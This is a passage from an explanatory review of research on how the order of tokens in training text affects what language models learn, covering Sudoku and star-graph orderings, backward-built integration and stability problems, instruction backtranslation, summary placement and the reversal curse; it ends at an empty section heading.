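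An and colleagues also think that a bad order leads models to look for connections that do not exist. The first step of each derivation splits a number into parts, such as 2345 into 2 × 1000 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 5, and can be worked out from the problem alone. Models that wrote this step last took much longer to learn it. But they had already written a wrong answer and several wrong steps before reaching it, so their own errors may have misled them.

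Neither experiment tests the claim about textbooks directly. Both compared the ordinary order of the calculation or Lean proof with its reverse, and the ordinary order worked better. The researchers did not train a model on textbook proofs with the key lemma moved to the front, because they could not reliably check the proofs such a model would write.

### Filling in a Sudoku

Some problems have no single order that suits every case. In a Sudoku, the player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The easiest cell to fill next depends on the puzzle.

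In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million Sudokus. Each text listed the given cells and then the solution, writing every cell as a row, a column and a digit. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a perfect predictor would have no loss on the digits, whatever order the cells are listed in.

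One study compared a fixed order, a random order and the order in which a solving program filled the cells. The program uses seven strategies that people commonly use and tries the easier ones first. Some strategies only rule out digits, so the program may apply several before it can fill a cell. The training text shows the cells the program filled but not the strategies it used.

| Order of the cells in training | Cells correct | Whole puzzles correct |
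|---|---|---|
| Top left to bottom right | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Solver's order | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| Solver's order, with beam search | 98.03% | 94.21% |

Beam search keeps several partial solutions (five here) and returns the most probable one at the end. It helped because the model's main weakness was choosing which cell to fill. When Shah and colleagues had the solver choose each cell and the model supply only the digit, the model trained on the solver's order got 99.02% of cells right.

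The same help raised the random-order model's accuracy only to 54.57%. If hard cells had been its only problem, it should have done much better when it could start with the easy ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that trying to learn very hard deductions kept it from learning the simple ones. An early mistake also makes later cells harder, which may have lowered its score.

The solver's order also affected what the network represented internally. Human players often track which digits are still possible for each empty cell. The researchers could read these digits from the network's internal state with a simple linear classifier, although the training text never listed them.

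### A path whose first step depends on its end

When a model fails at Sudoku, it is hard to tell whether the computation was too long or the model learned something easier. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simpler task, called the star graph, to isolate the second cause. Several separate paths, or arms, lead away from a central node. The text lists all the connections in random order, names the center as the start and the tip of one arm as the goal, and then gives the path between them.

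Suppose one arm is 7 → 3 → 9 → 4, the other is 7 → 5 → 2 → 8, and the goal is 8. The answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. To write the 5, the model has to find which arm ends in 8, for example by tracing the connections back from 8 to 2 to 5. After that, it only has to look up where 5 leads and then where 2 leads.

When the model learns to predict the 2 in ordinary training, the correct 5 is already in the text, even if the model would have written something else. It can therefore look up the next connection and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

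Once the model has learned this shortcut, only the first step away from the center can train it to search. That single token provides a weak training signal, because tracing back from the goal takes several lookups, and an error in any of them usually makes the first step wrong too. A method that is nearly right therefore lowers the loss no more than guessing does.

They trained models on 200,000 random graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model, got completely right. For the middle column, they replaced the true path in the training input with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the list of connections alone.

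| Shape of the graph | Path from the start | Path from the start, true steps hidden | Path from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes on each path | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training from the start, the model did about as well as picking an arm at random. To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the model a random first step and let it continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, it almost always followed the arm it had been started on to the end, whether or not that arm led to the goal.

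Writing the path backward from the goal removed the problem, because only one connection leads into each node, so every step is a simple lookup. Two smaller models that started from random parameters also got over 96% of these paths right, except on graphs with 20 arms, where they got none.

The failure would barely affect the loss. On a graph with two arms and 20 nodes on each path, a model that guesses the arm and then follows it perfectly takes the wrong path half the time, yet its loss is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the whole path, which is less than 0.04 nats per token.

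### Whether the network could have computed the step

The experiment with hidden steps shows that the network could learn the right function on three of the five graph shapes. On those, GPT-2 Large found the correct first step in a single pass, without writing the path backwards first. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back towards the start. Ordinary training on the same graphs failed because the shortcut removed most of the training signal for learning this. On the other two shapes, the hidden-step model could not fit even its training data, so the computation may have been too hard there.

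*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that ordinary autoregressive transformers can learn the task perfectly, so the failure is not an absolute limit of next-token prediction either. The transformers trained on up to 50 million examples and had to predict the graph's list of connections as well as the path. Predicting the list apparently taught them to represent the graph's structure, which they could then use to find the path.

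Other remedies train the model to look ahead. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that transformers solved graphs with five arms when they also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the text itself by inserting a later node of the path near the beginning as a subgoal. With this change, models could solve longer graphs, even when they had to generate the subgoal themselves.

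A shortcut can also slow learning without preventing it. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) considers texts that name two siblings and then their parent. If the parent came first, a model could learn which children belong to each parent and pick any two. With the parent last, it tends to learn which sibling follows which, so it has to see nearly every pair. If each parent has *n* children, this takes about *n* times as many examples as learning each child's parent.

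Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that training on stories causes a similar problem. An author may plan a twist before writing the scenes that set it up, but a model can learn to predict the twist from those scenes without learning to plan them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text.

For Sudoku and four-digit multiplication, the more likely explanation is that the network has too much to compute at once. The top-left cell of a Sudoku may depend on dozens of deductions, and if that cell comes first, an eight-layer network has to complete them all in one pass. An and colleagues attribute the failure of answer-first multiplication to the network not learning from later steps, but the product may have been too hard to calculate without written working. No one trained the same networks to do either task in one pass, so these experiments don't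 separate the two explanations the way the star graph does.

### Searching for a better order

Researchers chose the reversed digits and the goal-first path by hand, because they knew how to solve the problems. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera search for a good order automatically in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025). They train a small model for one or two passes over data that mixes many orders, and keep the orders with the lowest loss. They then rearrange blocks of tokens within those orders and repeat the test.

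In one task, the model adds up a list of numbers but replaces any negative running total with zero. For the inputs 3, −5 and 4, the running totals are 3, 0 and 4. If the model writes the totals in order, each takes one addition, but if it has to write the last total first, it must work through the whole list before writing anything. On lists of 20 numbers, models got 99.6% of the answers completely right in the forward order and 5.6% in reverse.

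The search started from random orders and found the forward order for lists of 13 numbers, which have more than six billion possible orders. For lists of up to 40 numbers, it needed starting orders that already had some useful structure. It also rediscovered the reversed digit order for multiplication, which raised accuracy on products of up to 20 digits from 9.7% to 98.2%.

Putting every step after the steps it depends on does not guarantee success. Sato and colleagues tested systems of four quantities that influence one another over time, using four orders that all met this condition. In one system, two of the orders led to 100% accuracy and the other two to 0%. Neither the definition used by An and colleagues nor an argument based only on which values are available at each step would distinguish these orders.

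Early loss does not always show which order will give better accuracy. In another system, the search method chose an order with 1.4% accuracy over one with 64.5%, because their early losses were almost the same. Sato and colleagues limit their claims to calculations in which a small change to the input greatly changes the output. They note that common word combinations in ordinary language allow shortcuts in any order.

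In arithmetic, the best digit order depends on the operation. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) proposes writing first the digits that share the most information with the problem. This order averaged 94.96% accuracy across several tasks, compared with 74.84% for the normal order and 86.29% for reversed digits. An exhaustive search over orders reached 97.33%.

A model can also choose a different order for each problem. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained a masked diffusion model on the same Sudoku data. At each step, the model filled the cell with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely digits. With only 6 million parameters, it solved 89.49% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 87.18% solved by the larger model trained on the solver's order. When it filled cells in random order, it solved 6.88%.

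The diffusion model solved 49.88% of the harder puzzles, which the solver's seven strategies could not finish, and the solver-order model solved 32.57%. Order mattered less for Zebra puzzles, in which verbal clues determine facts such as who lives in which house. An autoregressive model solved 80.31% of these without the solver's order and 91.17% with it, while a diffusion model that chose its own order solved over 98%.

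For language, an automatic search leads back to the usual order. Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026), in *OrderGPT*, randomly labelled the positions in 80-token stretches of Wikipedia text, so the model was not given their order. They trained it on random orders and measured which positions it used to predict each of the others. They then arranged the positions so that strongly connected ones were close together. The result was almost exactly left to right, with a rank correlation of 0.999, and the model's final loss was close to that of a model trained in the normal order.

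This method mainly detects which tokens help to predict their neighbors. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a simple chain of dependent variables, a model with limited capacity can do better by following the chain in either direction than by averaging over random orders. The method also applies a single order to every text, so it could not show that a particular document would be easier to learn with its summary at the end.

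## Questions written to fit their answers, and summaries before their sources

Developers sometimes reverse the order of production on purpose. If a problem is hard to solve but easy to build from its solution, a program can choose a solution, work out a problem that fits it, and print the problem before the solution. A model trained on such pairs has to learn the inverse of what the program computed, just as it has to learn factoring when a text gives a product before its primes. This is useful only if a network can learn the inverse and the problems resemble the ones people want to solve.

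### Integrals made by differentiation

Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. This is much harder than differentiation, which follows a few fixed rules and always works. A full description of one general method of integration, the Risch algorithm, takes more than 100 pages, and some functions have integrals that can't be written in terms of the usual functions.

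Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used differentiation to make 40 million integration problems. Their program draws a random function F, differentiates it to get f, and stores the pair in the opposite order, with f as the problem and F as the answer. For example, if F = x sin x, the product rule gives f = sin x + x cos x. The transformer reads sin x + x cos x and learns to write x sin x.

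They also built problems forwards, by drawing random functions and keeping those that a computer algebra program, SymPy, could integrate. A third method used integration by parts, which turns a known integral into a new one. If f and g are the derivatives of F and G, then:

∫ F g = F G − ∫ f G

With F = x and G = −cos x, the known integral of −cos x gives the integral of x sin x, which is sin x − x cos x.

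Anyone can check a proposed integral by differentiating it, so Lample and Charton counted a problem as solved if any of the model's 50 best candidates was right. The table gives the percentage of new problems from each source that the model solved.

| Training problems | Forward-built tests | Backward-built tests | By-parts tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
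| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The model solved 99.6% of 500 backward-built problems, and the commercial program Mathematica solved 84.0% with 30 seconds per problem. The comparison favors the model because those problems came from the same generator as much of its training data.

### Why the learned inverse depends on the construction

The forward and backward methods tend to produce different problems, but their answers to the same problem always match, because a function has only one integral apart from an added constant. In the example above, x sin x was an answer. The backward method can produce x sin x as a problem only by randomly generating sin x − x cos x, which is less likely than generating x sin x because the expression is longer. To produce x³ sin x as a problem, it would have to generate a particular expression with 15 operators,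 which it almost never will.

Backward-built problems averaged 70 tokens and their answers 21, while forward-built problems averaged 19 and their answers 50. Lample and Charton conclude that the model trained on backward-built problems had learned that integration shortens expressions, which is usually false for forward-built ones. The model failed to integrate functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. The product rule may have provided another shortcut. The derivative of x sin x is sin x + x cos x, where both x and sin x are still visible, so a network can learn to reassemble them, but the integrand x sin x has no such pair of terms.

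The high scores within each source cannot come from memorizing whole problems, since there are about 10³⁴ possible expressions. But *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) objects that many test problems are nearly identical to training problems. For instance, x sin 2x and x sin 3x differ only in a coefficient. It also questions whether training on all three sources removes the overfitting or only teaches the model each source's patterns. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) used hand-made tests and an automatic search to find many failures in integration models that did well on ordinary test sets.

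Checking the answer reveals a wrong integral but does not supply the right one. Partly for this reason, most work on machine learning in computer algebra now uses models to guide exact algorithms, according to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026).

### Stable systems and conserved quantities

Building problems backwards is most valuable where no forward method exists. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, applied it to the stability of dynamical systems, sets of equations that describe how quantities change over time. A system is stable if a state that starts close to equilibrium stays close. One way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function, which resembles energy. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, grows without limit with distance from the equilibrium, and never increases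 as the system moves. Mathematicians have no general method for finding one.

It is much easier to choose V and then build a system that never increases it. The simplest such system always moves straight downhill on V, but then the model could recover V by integrating the equations, which is easier than the intended problem. Alfarano and colleagues therefore multiplied each part of the downhill motion by a random non-negative function and added random sideways motion, which leaves V unchanged.

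For V = x² + y², moving downhill gives x′ = −2x and y′ = −2y, where the prime means the rate of change. Adding a sideways motion of (y, −x) gives:

- x′ = −2x + y
- y′ = −2y − x

V still falls, at a rate of 4x² + 4y², but the equations are no longer just its derivatives with the sign changed.

A carelessly built problem can reveal its own answer. Alfarano and colleagues give the example of finding the roots of a polynomial. If the program picks the roots 3, 5 and 7 and writes the polynomial as (X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7), the model can copy the roots. Multiplying out the factors removes the clue. For the same reason, they simplified their stability problems and avoided sideways motions that would leave a revealing factor in the equations.

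They trained a model on a million backward-built polynomial systems and tested it on systems that an existing solver could handle. It found Lyapunov functions for 73% of them. It scored 35% on the related task of finding barrier functions, which don't have to be strictly positive away from the equilibrium. Adding 300 solved examples of that second task to the training set raised the first score to 83% and the second to 89%. The transfer was much better than for integration, so the model had not simply learned to undo the generating program.

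The researchers then generated random polynomial systems with two to five equations and discarded those that a simple test showed to be unstable. The model with the 300 extra examples found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of the rest, compared with 0.7% for a standard solver and 2.1% for the best earlier neural method. But a model trained only on 300,000 forward-built barrier functions reached 8.0%, so the backward construction explains only part of the gain. The backward construction matters more for non-polynomial systems, where no solver could have supplied the training answers. A model trained on both kinds of system solved 12.7% of the non-polynomial ones.

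Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *FISolver* for first integrals, quantities that stay constant as a system moves. If a program picks V = x² + y² and the equation x′ = y, V stays constant only if 2xx′ + 2yy′ = 0, so the other equation must be y′ = −x. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on problems built this way, solved 63.7% of a hard test set when it could propose 70 answers to each problem, while Mathematica solved 23.3%. Zhong and colleagues also recommend mixing in some forward-built examples, because backward-built ones may lack forms that are common in the systems people study.

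### Instructions written for existing text

Developers can use the same approach to train assistants. They need pairs of instructions and good responses, which are expensive to write by hand. The web already contains plenty of text that would make a good response if someone had asked for it. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write the missing instructions. They worked in four steps:

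1. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained language model, on 3,200 human-written pairs with the response first, so that it learned to predict the instruction from the response.
2. They gave this backward model 502,000 passages from web pages and had it write an instruction for each.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the human-written pairs in the usual order, and asked it to rate each new pair on a five-point scale.
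4. They trained a new model on the best pairs and the human-written ones, with the instruction first. This model rated all the new pairs again, and the researchers trained the final model on the new selection.

The ratings are necessary because a generated instruction may not fit its passage, whereas a derivative always fits the function it came from. The strictest threshold kept 41,821 pairs, about 8%. The model kept improving as more of these filtered pairs were added, but adding unfiltered pairs did not improve it. Training on the filtered pairs alone was no better than training on the human-written pairs alone, and combining the two worked best.

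On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares two models' responses, the final model with 65 billion parameters won 83.7% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same collection, scored 71.8%.

Training models to imitate reasoning written to reach a known answer did harm in the mathematics experiments by Lee and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained their final model only on the response tokens, which came from text written by people. The model received the generated instructions as input but did not learn to write them. This probably explains much of the difference in results, though no one has compared the two cases directly. Li and colleagues also varied which pairs the model trained on, not the order within each pair, so their experiments do not measure the effect of order.

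### Expanding a summary or compressing a source

Abstracts and headlines resemble these generated instructions, because people usually write them to fit an existing text. With S for the summary and D for the source document, the chain rule gives:

log p(S) + log p(D | S) = log p(D) + log p(S | D)

The model learns to expand a summary into a full document when the summary comes first (left), and to compress a document into a summary when the document comes first (right).

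Suppose a document consists of two random digits and its summary is their sum, so the summary of 3 and 4 is 7. There are 100 equally likely documents, so a perfect predictor's total loss is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, whether the document or the summary comes first.

| Part of the text | Summary first | Source first |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 7 | 8 in 100: 2.53 nats | certain: 0 |
| First digit, 3 | 1 in 8: 2.08 nats | 1 in 10: 2.30 nats |
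| Second digit, 4 | certain: 0 | 1 in 10: 2.30 nats |

A model has to add two digits to predict a sum that comes after them. If the sum comes first, the model has to know how often each sum occurs to predict it, and then subtract the first digit from the sum to predict the second. Similarly, the counts in a trial report have to fit the percentage given earlier in its abstract.

Summaries are much shorter than their sources. If a paper has 6,000 words and its abstract has 200, a model that sees the abstract first can use it to help predict all 6,000 words. If the abstract comes last, only its 200 words train the model to summarize, although that training may also improve how the model represents what it reads.

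A model trained mostly on papers with the abstract first can still learn to summarize, because many papers have a conclusion and some web pages end with a short summary. These train the model directly to predict a summary from the text before it.

### Short descriptions before or after documents

No known pretraining study has compared models trained on the same documents, differing only in whether full summaries came before or after the documents. In the closest experiment, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used short descriptions instead. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and added each document's web address, a score for its educational quality, or its topic and format, either before or after the text. The table shows average scores on nine tests of knowledge and language understanding. A model trained without descriptions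 scored 46.7.

| Description | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, detailed | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in free text | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The free-text topics, which another language model wrote, are the closest of these to a summary. With them in either position, the model needed about 80 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's performance after 100 billion. Web addresses worked better in front, where the model needed only 60 billion.

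When a description came before the document, Fan and colleagues left it out of the loss, so the model learned only to predict the document from it. When the description came last, the model also learned to predict the description. They suggest that this encourages the network to compress the document into its internal state. But the model trained to predict detailed quality scores, though very accurate at it, carried less information about the topic in its internal state than the model trained on rounded scores.

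A summary placed before a document can also lower the training loss without teaching the model much. The last part of a web address often names the subject of the page, and Fan and colleagues attribute a faster fall in loss to the model copying words from it. But the model trained with only that part before each document had an average test score of 46.9, barely above the ordinary model's. Across their experiments, lower training loss did not reliably come with better test scores.

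Other studies have put short descriptions before the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), topics of two or three words, such as "technology leader biography", helped about as much as web addresses. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model trained with the type, language, domain and source placed before each text. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was no longer trained to predict these descriptions but still received them as context. Neither study tested putting the descriptions after the text.

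It is therefore only an inference that moving summaries to the end would make a model better at compression and worse at expansion. The results for free-text topics suggest the effect on general ability could be small. But an abstract reveals far more of a paper than a topic does, including its main numbers, so where it appears might matter more.

### Questions before documents

When a question and a document are in the same text, an autoregressive model can use the question while reading the document only if the question comes first. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) makes this point about prompts. When the two are separate training examples, the question can affect how the model learns from the document only by changing the model's parameters beforehand.

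In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until it could predict almost every word. It then answered only 27.6% of questions about those articles correctly, whereas before this training it had answered 72.2% correctly with the article in its prompt. A very low loss on a document therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it.

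The usual remedy is to train the model afterwards on questions and answers about separate practice articles, but this raised the score only to 30.3%. Jiang and colleagues got 48.1% by training first on the practice questions, then on those questions mixed with the practice articles, and finally on the test articles. They think a model that has already learned how people ask for facts stores new facts in a more accessible form.

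To test the order more directly, they trained on each practice article and its questions three times, always before the test articles. When the model saw all the repetitions of the questions before any of their article, it answered 38.2% of the test questions correctly. When the article's repetitions came first, it answered 27.2%, about the same as with no practice at all. The gap was much smaller when they went through the whole practice set three times, with 45.9% when the questions came just before their article and 43.2% when they came just after. This is probably because, after the first pass, the model had already seen the questions when it read the article again, in either order.

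## Facts stated in one direction only

Most texts state a relation in only one direction. Articles about Tom Cruise may mention that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few articles start with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then name her son. A model trained on such texts learns to name the mother given the son, but answering a question that starts from the mother requires predicting the son given the mother, which the training loss never measures.

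### Invented people and real parents

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure and tested for it with facts about fictional people. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", so no model could have seen the facts before. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on three groups of 30 facts. In one group the name always came first, in another the description did, and in the third each fact appeared both ways in separate documents, which gave the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

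The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly when the questions used new wordings.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is lower than the 96.7% score partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Picking one of the 30 names at random would score 3.3%, so the models did no better than chance when tested in the opposite order.

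A model could score zero and still have learned something, so Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong name. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the wrong one. None of the 12 runs, across four model sizes, showed a significant difference. Other training settings, another family of models and a larger set of 40,000 documents did not help.

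The same pattern appeared with instructions. Llama models fine-tuned on sentences of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered over 80% of the questions correctly. When the sentences gave the answer before the question, accuracy was below 7%.

The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. After three worked examples, the three larger GPT-3 models reversed every fact, and the smallest scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other. The models can therefore draw the inference, but they fail to retrieve the reversed fact from their weights. As with the 81 multiplications, someone with a list of the 30 names could probably find the answer by running the model forwards on each one.

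To test facts about real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it to name a child of each of those parents, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even though they counted a pair as correct if at least one of ten tries succeeded. The 33% covers only pairs where GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so the figure for all the parents would probably be lower.

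This test is less conclusive than the one on invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4's training text stated each fact in one order or both, and the model may avoid questions about people who are not famous because OpenAI trained it to protect privacy. Llama-1 models, which had no such training, also did much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training cannot be the whole explanation.

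### Which training texts affect an answer

Fine-tuning on a few dozen facts differs from ordinary pretraining. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the same asymmetry in pretrained models. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much the probability of an output would change if a particular text had slightly more weight in the training data.

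One of their test sentences was "The first President of the United States was George Washington", and they measured how training texts influenced the probability of the name. For a model with 810 million parameters, a phrase like "first President of the United States" came before the name in all of the most influential texts.

They then wrote their own training sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Different wordings had a similar influence as long as the name came after the office. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the office made no further difference. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, because training on a name makes it slightly more probable after any question. Sentences about an invented substance gave the same result.

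Order also mattered for translation from English into Mandarin, where the most influential texts mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages reduced influence at least tenfold, but in their printed example, from a model with 52 billion parameters, it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020, so the English added little when it came second.

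They suggest an explanation based on the network's layers. A transformer builds up its representation of the words it has read from the lowest layers, and works out the details of the next word in the highest ones. Training on a sentence that starts with "George Washington" changes how the lower layers represent the name. But to answer a question about the first president, the upper layers have to produce the name, and those layers have separate weights.

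As the researchers point out, influence functions only approximate the effect of small changes around the final weights, so they could miss generalization that develops over a long training run. Berglund and colleagues avoided this weakness by fine-tuning models on the sentences, and they still found no transfer.

### Reverse questions in newer models

A common fact usually appears in both directions somewhere in a large training set, which hides the problem. But as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, many facts appear rarely or only once. Some famous texts also have a fixed order. When they tested GPT-4 in March 2024, it could give the next line of the US national anthem, but it gave the wrong line when asked what comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave".

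The gap has narrowed but not closed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all except Gemini-2.5-Flash recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. GPT-5's recall rate was 82.9% for direct questions and 74% for reverse ones. Letting the models reason before answering reduced both this gap and the gap between popular and less popular facts.

When the models only had to recognize the right answer, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of them and about equally hard for the other four. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

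Recognition is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the prompt contains the answer. To decide whether Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, a model can start from Tom Cruise and use the fact in the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in a similar way, since the model can write down likely names and check each one in that direction. One would expect both results from a model that stores the fact in only one direction and can search.

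The failure seems to come from word order rather than from confusion about what an inverse relation means. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reached this conclusion by using artificial facts to separate the two explanations. Training on facts in both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

### Why training changes only one weight

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out what happens during training in a one-layer transformer. Each sentence has three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. For example, "A → B" could mean that A is the parent of B, and "B ← A" that B is the child of A. The training data includes some pairs in both forms and others in only one.

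The model's predictions depend on a table of weights, Y, with a row for each input token and a column for each possible next token. The argument has four steps:

1. **The start.** All the weights are zero. With M tokens in the vocabulary, each has a probability of 1/M after any input.
2. **The prediction.** In this simplified model, the relation token can attend only to tokens before it, and the only one is A. The probability that B comes next is therefore exp(Y[A, B]), divided by the sum of exp(Y[A, x]) over all tokens x.
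3. **The update.** Training on "A → B" changes only row A. With a learning rate η, it adds η(1 − p(B | A)) to Y[A, B] and subtracts η p(x | A) from each other weight Y[A, x].
4. **The reverse question.** To answer "B ←", the model uses row B. That row changes only when B comes first in a training sentence. If B never does, the row stays at zero and the probability of A stays at 1/M.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens and the learning rate is 1. After one step, Y[A, B] is 0.99 and the other weights in row A are −0.01, so the probability of B after A rises from 1% to 2.7%, while the probability of A after B stays at exactly 1%. Zhu and colleagues prove that with enough training the forward probability approaches 1, but the reverse probability never rises above 1/M.

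The proof covers a very limited model. The relation token doesn't affect the model's predictions, so the model can't represent the rule that one relation is the inverse of the other. It therefore can't learn anything about the other pairs from those that appear in both directions. Each token also has its own row and column, so training on one token doesn't change the parameters for the others, whereas tokens in a real network share parameters.

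Zhu and colleagues partly address the sharing with another simple model, in which each token is a random vector and the vectors overlap slightly. For any small number ε, they show that with enough dimensions and a small starting weight matrix, the following very probably holds throughout training:

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

If ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a millionth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 87% of its own starting value, so the overlap allows very little transfer.

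They also trained transformers with 24 layers, which can use the relation token. Of 200 pairs, 140 appeared in both directions and 60 in only one. The models learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but their probabilities for the 60 missing sentences were no better than random guessing. The weights showed the same asymmetry as in the theory, with a high score for B after A while the score for A after B stayed near zero.

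The same applies to chains of facts. If a model learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences, neither sentence strengthens the weight from A to C. The model can still reach C by writing B first and continuing from there, which is another reason writing out the working before an answer can help.

### Sentences that add no information

Results like these led many researchers to treat the curse as an inherent limit of autoregressive models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They add identity sentences to the training data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about marriages. They prove that a one-layer model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" and these sentences learns that Bob's wife is Alice.

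Their model adds up the scores that a person and a relation give to each possible answer:

scores = ½ W(person) + ½ W(relation)

W is a product of two matrices, which are the only parts that training changes. The proof depends on several assumptions about the rest:

- Attention always gives the person and the relation equal weight.
- Each person has a separate vector at right angles to all the others, and so does the forward relation, "husband".
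- The vector for the inverse relation, "wife", is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband".
- The vector for the identity relation, "name", is zero, which is the sum of the other two.

Many matrices W would answer all the training questions correctly. Among those that give each correct answer a sufficient lead, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The proof assumes that only one of these matrices has the smallest norm. Minimizing the nuclear norm favors matrices whose rows share a few patterns.

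The effect is easiest to see with one couple. This example leaves out the relations for now, and each number measures how strongly a name in the question points to a particular person in the answer.

| Name in the question | Points to Alice | Points to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

The identity sentences require the links from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob, and the forward fact requires the link from Alice to Bob. Nothing in the training data fixes x, the link from Bob to Alice. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so the solution with the smaller norm includes the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, only the link from Alice to Bob is required, and the solution with the smallest norm sets the other three to zero.

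The model also has to distinguish questions that ask for a husband from those that ask for a wife, which depends on the assumption that the two relations have opposite vectors. Training on forward facts makes "husband" raise the scores of all the husbands relative to the wives. Because "wife" is the same vector with the opposite sign, it raises the scores of all the wives, even though the model has never trained on a question about a wife. The vectors therefore already encode that one relation is the inverse of the other, and the model only has to learn who is married to whom.

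Ma and colleagues defend the assumption by citing older work on word vectors, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". But the vector for an inverse relation can't always be the exact negative of the original. "Is married to" is its own inverse, so its vector would have to equal its own negative and so be zero. The model then couldn't distinguish a question about Alice's spouse from one about her name.

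The theorem is also consistent with the one by Zhu and colleagues, who train a single table of weights rather than a product of two matrices. In their model, "The name of Bob is Bob" would change the row for Bob but raise only the score for Bob. The link from Bob to Alice appears only when training favors a small nuclear norm.

### The identity sentences in a language model

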